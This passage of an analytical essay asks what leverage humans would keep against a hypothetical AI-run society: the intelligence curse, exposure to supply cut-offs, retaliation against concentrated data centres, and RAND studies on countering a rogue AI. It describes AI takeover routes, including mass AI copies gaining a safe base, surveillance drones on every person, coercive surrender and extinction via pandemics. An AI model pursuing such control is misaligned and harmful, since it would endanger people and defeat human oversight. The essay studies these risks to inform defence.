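The economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson proposed in 2000 that fear of revolution led elites in western Europe to give the vote to people who would use it to tax them. In their theory, the poor can threaten a revolution only occasionally, perhaps during a slump or after a war. The elite could offer them money to stop, but the poor know the payments might end once the danger has passed. The vote is a more believable promise because it lets the poor set taxes later, when they can no longer threaten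 a revolution. Britain extended the vote in 1832 and 1867, both times after serious unrest. Other scholars give more weight to competition between political parties, which could also lead politicians to look for new voters.

The threat of revolt may also explain why some oil-rich rulers spend generously on their people. *The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) discusses a comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea by the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog. Both countries earned slightly more than $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and each had kept the same autocrat since the 1970s. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea they fell only from 263 to 109, and the president's circle kept most of the wealth. Eibl and Hertog think that Gulf rulers, especially Oman's, built welfare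 states because they faced credible threats of revolt.

People whose work a government doesn't need may still win concessions from it if they can make trouble. Drago and Laine doubt that this would protect them from a government with advanced AI, which could detect most plots early and use cheap armed drones against the rest. They add that rulers who give in to a revolt can go back on their concessions later, though Acemoglu and Robinson argue that giving people the vote makes this harder.

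### What happens when nobody needs the citizens

Drago and Laine call their prediction the "intelligence curse", after the "resource curse" that is supposed to afflict oil states. They think powerful governments and companies care about ordinary people because those people make them money or can remove them from power. Once AI does the work, the first reason disappears. For example, many parents might still want a human teacher for their children, but a government that gained nothing from educated workers would have less reason to pay for schools.

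They expect this curse to be stronger than the oil curse. An oil state still needs people as engineers, officials and soldiers, and it has some reason to develop other industries because the oil will run out. AI could do those jobs, and it wouldn't run out.

Kulveit and colleagues reach a similar conclusion without assuming that anyone wants to exclude the public. A company that insists on human managers loses business to one that doesn't, and a country that insists on human officials and soldiers falls behind its rivals. Each step may look sensible to the people who take it. Elections might continue even as politicians rely on AI to tell them which laws to pass, how to write them and what existing laws mean.

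The two accounts differ over who would hold the leverage afterwards. Drago and Laine mostly expect it to pass to the people who own or control the AI, at least for a while. Kulveit and colleagues think those people could lose it too, if AI systems made decisions too quickly and in too much detail for anyone to oversee. In Mohseni's example both happen in turn, because the elite outlasts everyone else, but it too needs the AIs' care once θ passes 0.92.

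Redistribution would not necessarily solve the problem. Kulveit and colleagues point out that if people lived on state payments funded by AI profits, the state would no longer need their taxes, and they would depend on the state for their income. They would be richer than without the payments, but the state would have leverage over them.

### Votes, property and regulation

However, people in many countries already have votes, property and governments that can regulate AI companies. They could use all three before they lost their economic importance.

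Norway is the best evidence that this can work. It has put its oil money into a fund worth over $1.7 trillion, or more than $300,000 for each Norwegian, and it remains one of the world's most stable democracies. Ross found no discernible harm from large oil discoveries in Norway, Britain or the United States. Drago and Laine cite a 2019 study by Tania Masi and Roberto Ricciuti in which most states became less democratic after finding oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not. So the countries where the leading American AI companies operate might be more like Norway than Equatorial Guinea.

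Drago and Laine reply that few countries could copy Norway, which had decades of stable democracy and an honest civil service before it found any oil. Norway's example is also limited because its government has always depended on its citizens. Although it has shared out wealth that most of them did nothing to produce, oil provides only about 30% of state revenue, and Norwegians still run the ministries and serve in the army.

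Property could protect people who no longer had useful work, if they owned enough of it. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) propose a new kind of company, run by AIs but owned by identifiable people. It could hold property and make contracts, and courts could trace its AIs' actions to a human owner. The main aim is to settle who is responsible when an AI causes harm, but the arrangement would also keep AI businesses at least legally owned by humans.

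Most people would gain little from this leverage unless they held shares. Shareholders would give an AI manager the digital certificate needed to spend the company's money, so they would also have to trust the courts. If the manager stopped paying dividends, they would need someone able to make it pay.

People might also resist these changes. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises Kulveit and colleagues for describing a society that slides towards disaster with hardly any opposition. He expects resistance like that of the English textile workers who broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, or the Hollywood writers who went on strike in 2023 and demanded rules on AI. Many of the workers AI now threatens are skilled professionals, who may find it easier to organise. He also expects countries to differ, with the European Union perhaps better able than the United States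 to soften the loss of jobs.

This is a fair criticism, because people who saw that they were losing influence could vote for limits on AI while their votes still counted. But Jedlička acknowledges that the machine-breakers' direct impact was short-lived. Differences between countries may help people in some of them but hurt the common cause, since a country that restricts AI can lose business to one that doesn't.

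### What a united front would take

If North and South sold their electricity together, they might get terms worth 110 each. The AI-run society could then offer South 120 to sell alone. South would gain 10, and North would fall to 40. When the contract came up for renewal, North would be desperate to win it, and bidding between the two regions would drive both down to 40. South would have done better to refuse the offer, unless it suspected that North was about to accept the same one.

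To stay united, the two regions would need a way to see each other's contracts and a penalty for selling alone that was larger than the 10 points South stood to gain. They could also pool their income, so that neither gained by taking the other's business. They would have to bring in any third region that could generate enough power to replace them. They would also need enough food and money to get through a stoppage, because a region that ran out after a month would have to settle on its own.

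Even then, they would be a united front of electricity producers. A region with no power stations would get nothing unless North and South demanded terms for it too. To protect everybody, the front would have to include the people who own chokepoints, who have the most to offer an AI-run society and could often get better terms for themselves alone.

Jedlička's political scenario suggests how hard this could be. He imagines a bloc of "AI-loyalists", whose jobs and investments depend on AI, opposed by people who have lost work or independence because of it. The loyalists might include the engineers and electricians whose refusal to work would do the most damage.

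One sign that people had failed to unite would be more regions making separate deals, offering cheaper power or weaker rules to win AI business. Another would be suppliers getting worse terms at each renewal even though the AIs needed them as much as ever. Drago and Laine suggest watching where governments get their money. Company taxes provided 11.5% of the average OECD state's revenue in 2022, while Saudi Arabia gets about 75% of its revenue from oil. A government that came to rely on AI companies as heavily as Saudi Arabia relies on oil would lose little if its citizens stopped working.

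The change could easily go unnoticed in average living standards. If the well-being of the richest 5% rose from 100 to 300 and everyone else's fell from 100 to 90, the average would be 100.5, slightly higher than before AI, even though 95% of people were worse off.

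## What people would lose if supplies were cut off

In the examples so far, people's well-being falls from 100 to 40 if bargaining fails, which makes their exposure (δ) 0.6. That figure is only an illustration, and Mohseni also assumes values for δ instead of measuring them. To estimate δ for a real population, we can go through the supplies an AI-run society would control, such as electricity, water, food, fuel, medicine and communications. For each, we need to know how much people could still produce themselves, how long their stocks would last and how badly they would suffer once those ran out.

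One supply often depends on another, so we can't simply add up the losses. A town with a full reservoir still has dry taps if its pumps have no power. The length of the cut-off matters too. A hospital with a generator may manage well for a day, but not once the diesel runs out.

### Restriction without violence

An AI-run society could make people much worse off without attacking anyone. It could stop supplying electricity, as a power company does when a customer hasn't paid. It could ration electricity to four hours a day, or supply as much as people wanted if they gave up some land. Rationing might work better than a complete cut-off, since people with four hours of power still have something to lose.

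An AI-run society could also outbid people for supplies. Suppose the households in a region spend $10 million a month on electricity at 10 cents a kilowatt-hour, which buys 100 million kilowatt-hours. If AI companies then bid the price up to 50 cents and the households can't spend any more, they can buy only 20 million, even though the power company will still sell to anyone at the market price. An AI-run society could cause this merely by growing. Being outbid would also leave people with less money and smaller stockpiles for getting through a later dispute.

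Losing communications would make it harder for people to act together. If North and South, the two electricity-producing regions in the earlier example, could talk only over the AIs' network, they would struggle to stay united during a stoppage once the AIs cut them off.

### What blockades have done

Cuba's experience in 2026 shows how the loss of one supply spreads to others. In early January the United States cut off oil from Venezuela, Cuba's main supplier. Weeks later, its threat of tariffs stopped shipments from Mexico and other countries. *Cuba is going dark under US pressure* (Torres and Rios, 2026) reports that by mid-March rubbish lorries stood idle, blackouts had grown longer and the water supply had begun to fail, because Cuba uses oil for both vehicles and power stations. The first nationwide blackout of the blockade came on 16 March, about ten weeks after the Venezuelan oil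 stopped. Another in July left 9.6 million people without power, according to the South China Morning Post's *More hardship in fuel-starved Cuba, hit by third nationwide blackout this year* (2026).

Sick and poor people suffered early. In March the president said tens of thousands of Cubans were waiting for operations because hospitals lacked electricity. YAC News' *Cuba's hospitals ration care as U.S. widens sanctions* (2026) put the number above 100,000 in November, with 3.5 million people facing water shortages. Petrol cost up to $10 a litre on the black market, according to Reporter.gr's *Η κυβέρνηση της Κούβας ανακοίνωσε ότι ξέμεινε από πετρέλαιο*, which cites Reuters. The Los Angeles Times' *'It's the people who are suffering.'* (2026) describes a security guard who earned $5 a month, so a litre at that price would have cost her two months' pay. Cuba already had blackouts and food shortages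 before the blockade, so the blockade didn't cause all of this hardship, and many Cubans blame their own government.

By late March the American and Cuban governments were discussing a deal that would probably include some economic opening and perhaps limited changes to Cuba's leadership. The Insider's *Trump's man in Havana?* reports that President Trump had expected the Cuban government to collapse without further American action. In November the United States was still widening its sanctions, which suggests it hadn't got what it wanted. The Cubans who went without water and surgery had little say in what their leaders conceded, so their heavy losses did not quickly produce a settlement.

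The Allied blockade of Germany in the First World War took longer to cause severe hunger. Germany had imported perhaps a quarter to a third of its food, along with nitrates for fertiliser. Bread rationing began in early 1915, but the worst shortages came in the winter of 1916–17, when many townspeople lived largely on turnips. Farmers generally ate better than the urban poor. Estimates of civilian deaths range from roughly 400,000 to 760,000.

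Germany held out for four years under the Allied blockade in the First World War, partly because it grew most of its own food. The blockade was only one of the reasons it stopped fighting. The Allies kept the blockade in place after the armistice, and in March 1919 Germany agreed to hand over its merchant ships in return for food. People whose farmland belonged to the AI-run society would be able to hold out for much less time.

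### How long the food would last

Cities hold little food. William Graham, who chaired a commission on threats to American infrastructure, agreed at a 2008 hearing that the average city has about three days' supply. The House Armed Services Committee published the hearing as *Threat Posed by Electromagnetic Pulse (EMP) Attack* (2009).

The world as a whole has several months' supply of food. Rural Voice's *FAO Cuts 2026 Global Cereal Output Forecast by 3.4 MT* reports that the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) forecasts 947 million tonnes of cereals in store at the end of the 2026–27 season, which is 31.6% of a year's use, or nearly four months' worth. *The Fragile State of Industrial Agriculture* (Moersdorf, Rivers and colleagues, 2023) gives a range of four to seven months for food reserves in general. A normal harvest adds little to these reserves. FAO's *World Food Situation*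 (2026) puts 2026 cereal production at 2,999 million tonnes and forecasts use of 2,965 million, leaving a surplus that would last about four days.

What people would lose if supplies were cut off could decide which side gives in first. An AI-run society that could operate its own power stations but still needed people to make chips could run for years on the chips it had, while people who depended on it for food would run short within months.

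### Farming without industry

People could go on farming after the stocks ran out, but they would grow much less without fertiliser, fuel and electric pumps. How much less depends most on nitrogen fertiliser, which factories make by turning nitrogen from the air into ammonia that crops can use. Our World in Data's *World population fed by synthetic nitrogen fertilizers* (2026) estimates that 48% of humanity relies on it for food, or about 3.9 billion of today's 8.2 billion people. The dataset takes this share from a 2008 paper and holds it constant for later years, though a separate estimate of 3.8 billion people for 2019 fits that share well.

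The share of people fed by synthetic fertiliser is uncertain because better seeds, irrigation and machinery raised harvests over the same period. Our World in Data's *How many people does synthetic fertilizer feed?* (2017) gives a range of 40% to 50%. Losing the fertiliser would not necessarily starve that many people, because rich countries use much of their harvest for animal feed and biofuel, and people could eat some of those crops instead.

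Moersdorf and colleagues estimated what would happen to harvests if a global disaster knocked out electricity and the industries that need it. They fitted a statistical model to yields of maize, rice, soybeans and wheat around the world, allowing for climate, soil, fertiliser, pesticides, irrigation and machinery. They then reduced the inputs to what farmers would have left after the disaster.

In the model's first year, farmers have enough diesel to keep their machines running and about a tenth of their usual fertiliser. Yields fall by 15% for soybeans and 37% for wheat, with rice and maize in between. From the second year, the stocks are gone and farmers use cattle to pull their ploughs. Yields are then 35% to 48% below normal, and up to 75% below in places such as Central Europe. Actual losses would probably be larger, because the model leaves out shortages of suitable seed and farmers'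 inexperience with older methods. An AI-run society that controlled the fuel depots could withhold the diesel from the start, so farmers would not have the easier first year.

Cole, Denkenberger and colleagues, in *Feeding Everyone if Industry is Disabled*, assume a worse harvest but reach a more hopeful conclusion. They calculate that with yields 60% below today's, roughly the level before industrial farming, the world could still grow 115% of the food people need if people ate the crops now used for animal feed and biofuel and halved their food waste.

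The margin is thin. American wheat yields in 1860 were about 70% below the world average in 2000. If all yields fell that far, the same measures would provide only about 86% of the food people need. Cole and colleagues' estimates for each continent show that the food would also be in the wrong places.

| Continent | Food stocks (months) | Food grown without industry (kcal per person per day) |
|---|---|---|
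| North America | 9.7 | 5,500 |
| South America | 5.0 | 3,300 |
| Europe | 6.9 | 1,300 |
| Asia | 3.4 | 2,200 |
| Oceania | 13.2 | 7,400 |
| Africa | 1.7 | 1,800 |
| World | 4.1 | 2,400 |

Africa's harvests shrink least in Moersdorf and colleagues' model, because many farmers there use little fertiliser or machinery. But the continent is still exposed, since its yields are already low and it has less than two months of food in store.

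Cole and colleagues propose moving 440 million people, 280 million from Europe and the rest from Africa, mostly to North America. They argue that wind-powered ships could carry them. They consider only what is technically possible and leave economics and politics for later work. That omission matters a lot here because an AI-run society might own the ships or the land where the migrants would settle. Other countries might also refuse to take them.

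Many of the same researchers looked at water, sanitation, shelter, medicine and transport in *Non Food Needs if Industry is Disabled* (Abdelkhaliq, Denkenberger and colleagues, 2016), and concluded that nearly everyone's needs could be met in the short and medium term. Cuba's experience gives some reason to doubt this, at least for medicine, because its hospitals were postponing operations within three months even though the country still had some fuel.

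### How many people might die

The harm from a power cut depends heavily on how long it lasts. In *Assessing the Impact of Catastrophic Electricity Loss on the Food Supply Chain*, Blouin, Herwix and colleagues (2024) built a model linking the electricity grid, fuel, the internet, transport and the workforce, and checked it against Venezuela's 2019 blackouts. They found that after a severe outage lasting weeks or months, Americans would eat much less, but there would probably still be enough food if it were shared fairly. If recovery took a year, there could be famine.

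Some estimates are far worse. At the 2008 hearing, Congressman Roscoe Bartlett described *One Second After*, a novel in which 90% of Americans die within a year of losing their infrastructure, and asked whether this was realistic. Graham replied that it was "in the correct range", reasoning that about 30 million people, a tenth of the population, could survive in a basically rural economy. Power Magazine reports that James Woolsey, a former director of the CIA, later gave the Senate two estimates of the share of the population that would die, two-thirds and 90%.

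There is little evidence for the 90% figure. *An assessment of threats to the American power grid* (2019) treats a long blackout as a serious danger but found no published model that produced this number. The figure is also hard to reconcile with Cole and colleagues' estimate that North America could grow 5,500 kilocalories per person per day without industry, more than twice what people need. If Americans starved in such numbers, it would probably be mainly because they couldn't plant, harvest and distribute the food in time. That could still kill a great many people, but how many would depend on how well Americans organised themselves.

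The number of deaths has a large effect on δ. Suppose survivors' well-being falls from 100 to 50, and we count the dead as 0. If nobody dies, δ is 0.5. If 10% of the population dies, the average falls to 45 and δ is 0.55. If 90% die, the average falls to 5 and δ is 0.95. With survivors still at 50, the 0.8 that Mohseni assumes for people outside the elite would mean that 60% of them died. If survivors were worse off than that, fewer deaths would give the same δ.

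These estimates also assume that people try to repair the damage and nobody stops them. An AI-run society could prevent repairs, which would make a long cut-off worse than estimated. But its power stations would still be working, so it could restore supplies quickly once people gave in. Even a permanent cut-off might not kill everyone. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* points out that people live in many different places and conditions and some might adapt, so anyone who predicts extinction has to explain why none of them would survive.

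### How much land people need

People could fit into a small part of the world. At Bangladesh's density of about 1,300 people per square kilometre, 8.2 billion people would need roughly 6.3 million square kilometres. That is about 4% of all land, or 6% of habitable land, which excludes ice, deserts and bare rock.

Feeding people takes much more space. Farming and grazing occupy about 44% of habitable land, more than seven times the area in the Bangladesh example. Crops alone cover 17.25 million square kilometres, according to Cole and colleagues. If that cropland could supply 115% of the food people need without industry, about 15 million square kilometres would be just enough. At today's yields, which are two and a half times as high, people on the same sparing diet would need only about 6 million square kilometres.

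| | Living space (million km²) | Cropland (million km²) | Share of all land |
|---|---|---|---|
| With industrial farming | 6.3 | 6 | 8% |
| Without it | 6.3 | 15 | 14% |

These totals are slightly too high, because Bangladesh's density already includes its own fields. But they are based on average farmland, so people left with only poor soil would need more. Still, cutting off fertiliser and fuel would more than double the cropland people needed. An AI-run society that wanted land for solar panels or factories might do better to keep supplying fertiliser in exchange for the fields people could then spare. People would eat as well as before, but they would no longer have enough land to feed themselves if the fertiliser stopped.

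### Communities that supply themselves

A village with its own well, woodland, fields and draught animals would lose much less than a city if supplies were cut off. Moersdorf and colleagues' results support this, since yields fall least in the places that use the least fertiliser and machinery. Draught animals would probably not be scarce. Cole and colleagues count 1.4 billion cattle, or one for every 1.2 hectares of cropland, whereas a pre-industrial farmer typically had one for every 7.4 hectares.

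Seed would be a bigger problem. Many farmers in industrial countries buy new seed from large companies every year, especially for maize, which is mostly hybrid. Seed saved from these crops may grow poorly, and Moersdorf and colleagues warn that there may not be enough seed of traditional varieties to plant all of today's cropland. Most people have also never farmed by hand, although some small farmers could teach them.

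Manure can't fully replace synthetic fertiliser. It returns nitrogen to the soil but adds none from the air, and today's farms have so much manure partly because synthetic fertiliser helped grow the animals' feed. Beans and peas do add nitrogen from the air, but they usually yield less than cereals.

Living this way all the time would also lower people's standard of living. Suppose a village has a living standard of 60 because it avoids depending on outside supplies, while its neighbours have a standard of 100. In a cut-off, the village falls to 55 and the neighbours to 40. The village is 15 points better off during the cut-off, but 40 points worse off in every year without one. Keeping some seed, tools and hand pumps in reserve would reduce living standards much less.

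A whole country could be self-sufficient without giving up modern industry. *Society's Resilience to a Total Loss of Agriculture* (2025) considers a scenario in which every crop fails but power stations and factories keep working, the reverse of the cases above. The United States has an advantage here because its large food reserves would give it time to develop other sources of food, and its varied industry could perhaps mostly keep going without trade.

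This kind of self-sufficiency would protect people only if they ran the industry themselves. A country with its own power stations and fertiliser plants would still be highly exposed if AIs operated them and no person knew how. Even a village that needed nothing from outside would still need its land and water, which a stronger neighbour could buy up, divert or take.

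## What damage people could threaten in return

Suppose a stronger neighbour dams the village's stream to run a factory. The villagers can't drive the neighbour out, but they can threaten to breach the dam unless it lets some water through. The threat works only if they can get past the guards. The breach must also harm the factory more than giving up some water would, or the neighbour has no reason to give way. And the neighbour has to believe that the villagers would do it, even though the flood would wash away their own fields.

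A threat against an AI-run society has to pass the same three tests. People must be able to carry it out, it must hurt the AIs more than giving in would, and people must be prepared to do it even if it destroys things they depend on. The retaliation cost, γ, measures only the damage. If people could destroy 20% of the society's output, but the AIs thought there was only a one in ten chance that people would try and succeed, the average loss would be 2%. AIs that cared only about the average loss would give up no more than 2% of their output to remove the threat.

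### Strikes and switches

A threat to strike is the easiest to believe, because strikers lose only their pay and can return the next day. Samsung, for example, gave way before its chip workers had missed a shift. But the threat loses its force as the society's independence, θ, approaches 1.

People can do harm by cutting the power to a data centre. While they run the grid, the threat is fairly believable, because they could switch off one data centre, keep the nearby hospital running and restore the supply if the AIs gave way. The threat of a general blackout would be less believable, because people would soon lose their water pumps and refrigerators, while data centres with their own power stations might keep running. If AIs ran the grid, people would have to seize or wreck the power stations to cut the supply.

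### A few very large sites

Computing is an obvious weak point because so much of it is in so few places. In September 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* estimated that 86 sites held 44% of the world's AI computing. By late November, Epoch AI was tracking 99 sites, whose computing hardware could draw a total of 15.7 gigawatts. The five largest sites accounted for 28% of that capacity.

People can threaten more damage now than they could after AI hardware had spread. On the September figures, losing ten average sites would remove about 5% of the world's AI computing. If the same computing were spread evenly over a million buildings, losing ten of them would remove 0.001%.

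Computing capacity doesn't seem to be spreading out across more sites yet. Cottier (2026), in *The record for computing capacity in a single data center has doubled*, found that the record had doubled every seven months since August 2024. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, total computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year, or doubled about every nine months. So the largest site's share has, if anything, been growing. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) includes a site planned for 2028 that would draw nearly twice as much power as today's largest. But AIs that feared an attack would have good reason to build smaller sites, even if they were less efficient.

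If people destroyed a data centre, the AIs that ran there could survive, because the files that make up an AI model fit on a few hard drives and copies could be stored elsewhere. But the society would lose the capacity to run them until it rebuilt. Companies now take less than two years to turn empty land into a working data centre, though replacing the chips could take longer if everyone needed them at once.

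Most of the large AI computing sites are in the United States, and Epoch AI found that five companies owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. The American government could order most of these sites to close. Another country would have to either persuade it to do so or attack the United States, so this threat is mostly available to one government and a few companies.

### What RAND found about last resorts

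*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a study from the American research institute RAND, examines what the United States could do, alone and at short notice, about a catastrophically dangerous AI that had spread around the world and could survive without human maintenance. Vermeer considers three of the more extreme options, lists what would have to be true for each to work, and judges how likely that is.

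The most destructive option would be to set off nuclear weapons high above the Earth, producing electromagnetic pulses that can damage electronics. Nobody knows how much damage the pulses would do, because buildings provide some shielding and the only real test would be to try it. The pulses could also cripple the power grids and computers that people needed to fight back. If the AI had shielded robots or good backups, people might suffer more damage than the AI. Other nuclear powers would also see what looked like the start of a nuclear war, and might respond in kind.

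Shutting down the internet would require controlling organisations in many countries, and the network has few central points of failure. A capable AI might find ways around a partial shutdown. Even a successful shutdown would only contain the AI, and people would then have to hunt it down without the internet.

Vermeer's third option was to fight the rogue AI with other AIs. One kind would copy itself widely and use up the computing the rogue AI needed, and another would find the rogue AI and delete it. He thinks these are somewhat more likely to work, but they remain speculative. Restrictions that kept these AIs under human control might also make them too weak to win. They could at least have whole data centres to themselves, while the rogue AI scavenged for computing. In an AI-run society, the ruling AIs would have the data centres, and the AIs fighting for people would have to scavenge.

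Vermeer concludes that existing technical tools probably wouldn't be reliable, and that governments should plan together in advance and concentrate on preventing a crisis. However, he deliberately leaves out both local measures, such as cutting power to a data centre, and attempts to deter or coerce an AI. Schelling stressed that hurting an opponent is different from defeating it. A shutdown that cut the AIs' output by 10% for a month might therefore win concessions even if it eliminated none of the AIs.

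People would also need to know which AIs to threaten. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise in which participants played the American president's senior security advisers during a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. A key need was working out who was responsible. Punishing innocent systems would not deter the attackers and would give those systems a reason to join the attack.

### Would people go through with it?

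Suppose bargaining has failed and people's well-being has fallen from 100 to 40. Destroying the data centres would lower it to 25, because hospitals, banks and food distributors use them too. People would gain nothing from destroying them unless the AIs then offered better terms, so AIs that understood this might ignore the threat.

The AIs could be wrong to ignore a threat of damage, because people often give up money to punish someone who treats them badly. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split some money, and the other can accept the split or reject it and leave both with nothing. Many people reject offers of less than about a fifth. But when economists ran the game in Indian villages for as much as several months' pay, hardly anyone rejected even a small share. With food and electricity at stake, people might be even more willing to accept bad terms.

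Schelling suggested making a very destructive threat more believable by threatening a risk of destruction instead of certain destruction. People might cut the power to a few data centres for an hour, then a day, then a week. Each step would be bearable but would raise the chance of a fight that neither side wanted. Either the AIs or the people might give way before that happened.

People could also build a machine that retaliates automatically, so that the threat wouldn't depend on anyone's willingness to carry it out. But then no one would be there to catch a mistake. In September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported incoming American missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm, but an automatic system might have launched a strike.

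The owners and engineers of the data centres might also refuse to take part if the AIs had already won them over with better terms.

### Winning by numbers

Holden Karnofsky, who was then an executive at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, argued in 2022 that AIs could defeat humanity without being any cleverer than people, because there could be so many of them. In Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, he imagined an AI, built around 2036, that could do anything a person could do from a computer. He assumed that training it would take 10³⁰ basic calculations and that running one copy would take 10¹⁴ a second. The computing used for training could then run copies for

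10³⁰ ÷ 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds,

or about 300 million years in total. That is enough for 300 million copies to work for a year each. They would outnumber the American armed forces by more than a hundred to one, and they could earn money to rent more computers and run more copies.

Karnofsky recognised that people could respond by shutting down the places where most of the servers were. The AIs would therefore need a safe base first, perhaps on property that human allies rented for them. From there they could build up until they were too dangerous to attack, as many small countries are today. An AI-run society would already be past this stage, since it would control the data centres and factories from the start.

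Karnofsky's training figure is still about 2,000 times the largest known training run, which Epoch AI puts at about 5 × 10²⁶ calculations. By his method, a run of that size gives only about 160,000 copies. But companies have since bought huge numbers of chips for running AI as well as training it. Josh You (2026), in *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)*, estimated that the world had the equivalent of 20 million H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip. At full speed, one H100 can do about 2 × 10¹⁵ simple calculations a second, enough for 20 of Karnofsky's copies. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* assumes that running a model uses only 5% to 30% of a chip's capacity, in which case the world's chips could run 20 to 120 million copies.

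Epoch AI also made an estimate that doesn't depend on Karnofsky's figure for running a copy. In 2025 OpenAI's models produced roughly 19 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) a day. A person thinks about 240,000 tokens in a working day, so if a model needed the same number to do the same work, OpenAI's models would equal 80 million workers. On software tasks, however, a model needed 800,000 to 8 million tokens to do a person's daily work, which lowers the estimate to between 2.4 and 24 million workers.

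| Estimate | Number of AI workers |
|---|---|
| Karnofsky's calculation for about 2036 | 300 million |
| His method with the largest known training run | 160,000 |
| All the world's AI chips in 2026, at his cost per copy | 20–120 million |
| Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI in 2025 | 7 million (range 400,000–300 million) |

The first three rows assume an AI as capable as the one Karnofsky imagined. Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI covers only tasks that AIs could do in 2025, and its range is so wide that its middle value means little. The growth rate is more informative. The world's capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, and three years at that pace would multiply it by almost 100. So Karnofsky's numbers look plausible, perhaps well before 2036. It is harder to show that AIs in those numbers would win, because even a hundred million AI programmers couldn't hold a power station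 without robots or people to guard it.

### Resistance and policing

Even a much stronger society might find it expensive to conquer people who could hide, sabotage machines and refuse orders. The United States spent about $2 trillion on its twenty-year war in Afghanistan, and the Taliban were back in power when it left. If conquest is this expensive, AIs might do better to offer terms that people would accept.

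But the Americans could go home, and their voters were tired of a war that killed American soldiers. An AI-run society might have nowhere else to go and would mostly lose machines, which it could replace. It could also watch people far more closely. East Germany's secret police had about 91,000 full-time staff, or one for every 180 citizens, and still couldn't watch everybody. AIs could assign several small drones to each person and build controls into every computer and robot, while leaving people to go about their lives until they tried something dangerous.

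Suppose policing took 100 watts per person, including the computing. Policing 8.2 billion people would then use 820 gigawatts, a little under a quarter of the electricity the world generates today. A society with a hundred times as much electricity would need less than a quarter of 1% of it. The 100 watts is only a guess, but even ten times as much would take less than 2.5% of that society's electricity.

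The surveillance system would have to keep working as long as there were people to watch, because a hidden group might, for example, eventually build its own AI. The group would have far less computing power than the society it opposed, so it would probably lose, but nobody knows how much harm it could do first. If policing people took few resources, they would lose much of their power to retaliate. AIs would also have one less reason to kill them, since AIs could control a dangerous population without killing it.

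### Killing everyone and making everyone surrender

In an earlier RAND study, published in May 2025, Vermeer worked with an engineer and a mathematician to examine whether AI could kill every human being if it tried. Vermeer describes the study in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* Their hypothesis was that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too numerous, adaptable and widely scattered. They tried to disprove it by examining nuclear war, pandemics and climate change.

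They found that nuclear war would probably leave survivors even if an AI could launch all of the world's 12,000 or so warheads. They considered engineered pandemics a plausible extinction threat, though the AI would still have to reach communities that had cut themselves off. Ordinary global warming wouldn't be enough, but some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and could make the Earth uninhabitable. In each case the AI would need to aim at extinction, control the necessary physical systems, persuade people to help it, hide its actions long enough to succeed, and carry on without human support. An AI-run society with θ near 1 could already carry on without human support and would probably control the necessary physical systems.

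This is only slightly reassuring, because a disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive. The species could recover, but almost everyone would have died despite their leverage.

In *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*, the Existential Risk Observatory objected that conquerors rarely need to kill everyone. It cites the German bombing of Rotterdam in 1940, which killed 1,150 people by the group's count. The Netherlands then surrendered, although the raid had killed only about 0.01% of its 9 million inhabitants. Once an AI had gained control this way, it could kill people later by any method and at any pace.

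The percentage doesn't include soldiers who had already died in the fighting, and some countries have held out through far heavier losses. One commenter also complained that the critics offered no detailed method of extinction that RAND had missed. But the Dutch surrendered partly because Germany threatened to bomb Utrecht next, so they were responding mostly to harm that hadn't happened yet. An AI-run society could make the same kind of threat, and being scattered across the planet wouldn't help people resist it.

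### The same damage in a larger economy

Suppose an AI-run economy produces 100 units a year and people could destroy 20 of them, so γ is 0.2. If the economy doubles every two years and people can still destroy only 20, γ falls to 0.1 after two years and to about 0.006 after ten.

The threat can still work at first. If people want only enough food and power to live on, and supplying it takes 5 units from the AIs, the AIs would still rather give up 5 than lose 20. The threat becomes less effective when people want a share of the growth, or when what they need becomes more valuable to the AIs. Land that would earn the AIs 5 units today might earn 160 once they had enough machines to use it. They would then rather take the land and accept the damage.

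A richer society can also afford better protection. Spending 3 units a year on guards and spare data centres takes 3% of output at the start and less than 0.1% ten years later. To keep up, people would have to find new ways to do damage about as fast as the economy grew, but the AIs would probably own most of the laboratories.

### How a threat can invite an attack

In 1940 the United States kept its Pacific fleet at Pearl Harbor, in Hawaii, to discourage Japan from attacking other countries in the region. Japan attacked the fleet in December 1941 because it was dangerous enough to be worth destroying and was within reach.

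People could face the same problem. Suppose they can destroy 20% of an AI-run society's output, and the AIs see a one in ten chance that they will. The average loss is 2%. If disarming people by force would reduce output by 3%, the AIs will leave them alone. But if people convince the AIs that the chance is one in four, the average loss rises to 5%, and the AIs would lose less by attacking first.

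The AIs might still prefer a deal if they would lose less than 3% by accepting it and trusted people not to carry out the threat afterwards. Making a threat is therefore more dangerous when it comes with large demands, or when people might carry it out whatever the AIs do. If people believed that the AIs' industry would soon make the Earth uninhabitable, the AIs would know that people had little to lose by fighting.

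Nuclear powers protect themselves against a first strike by keeping some missiles on submarines, which are hard to find. An attacker can't destroy all the submarines at once, so it gains less by attacking. People would need a way to retaliate that was equally hard to find, even though AIs might run the satellites, phones and repair yards. They would also have to prove that it existed, and the proof might help the AIs find it.

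Smaller threats are less likely to provoke a war. If people could cut off the AIs' electricity for a day, the AIs would have a reason to build their own power station, but not much reason to start a war. AIs that expected to outgrow a threat might wait, though people who expected the same would be tempted to carry it out early.

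## What terms people could expect

Two sisters dispute an inheritance of $100,000. If they go to court, the judge will award all of it to one of them, with even odds, and the lawyers will take $20,000. Each sister would get $40,000 on average from a trial, so both would do better with any split that gives each of them more than that. A settlement could therefore leave either sister with anything from $40,000 to $60,000.

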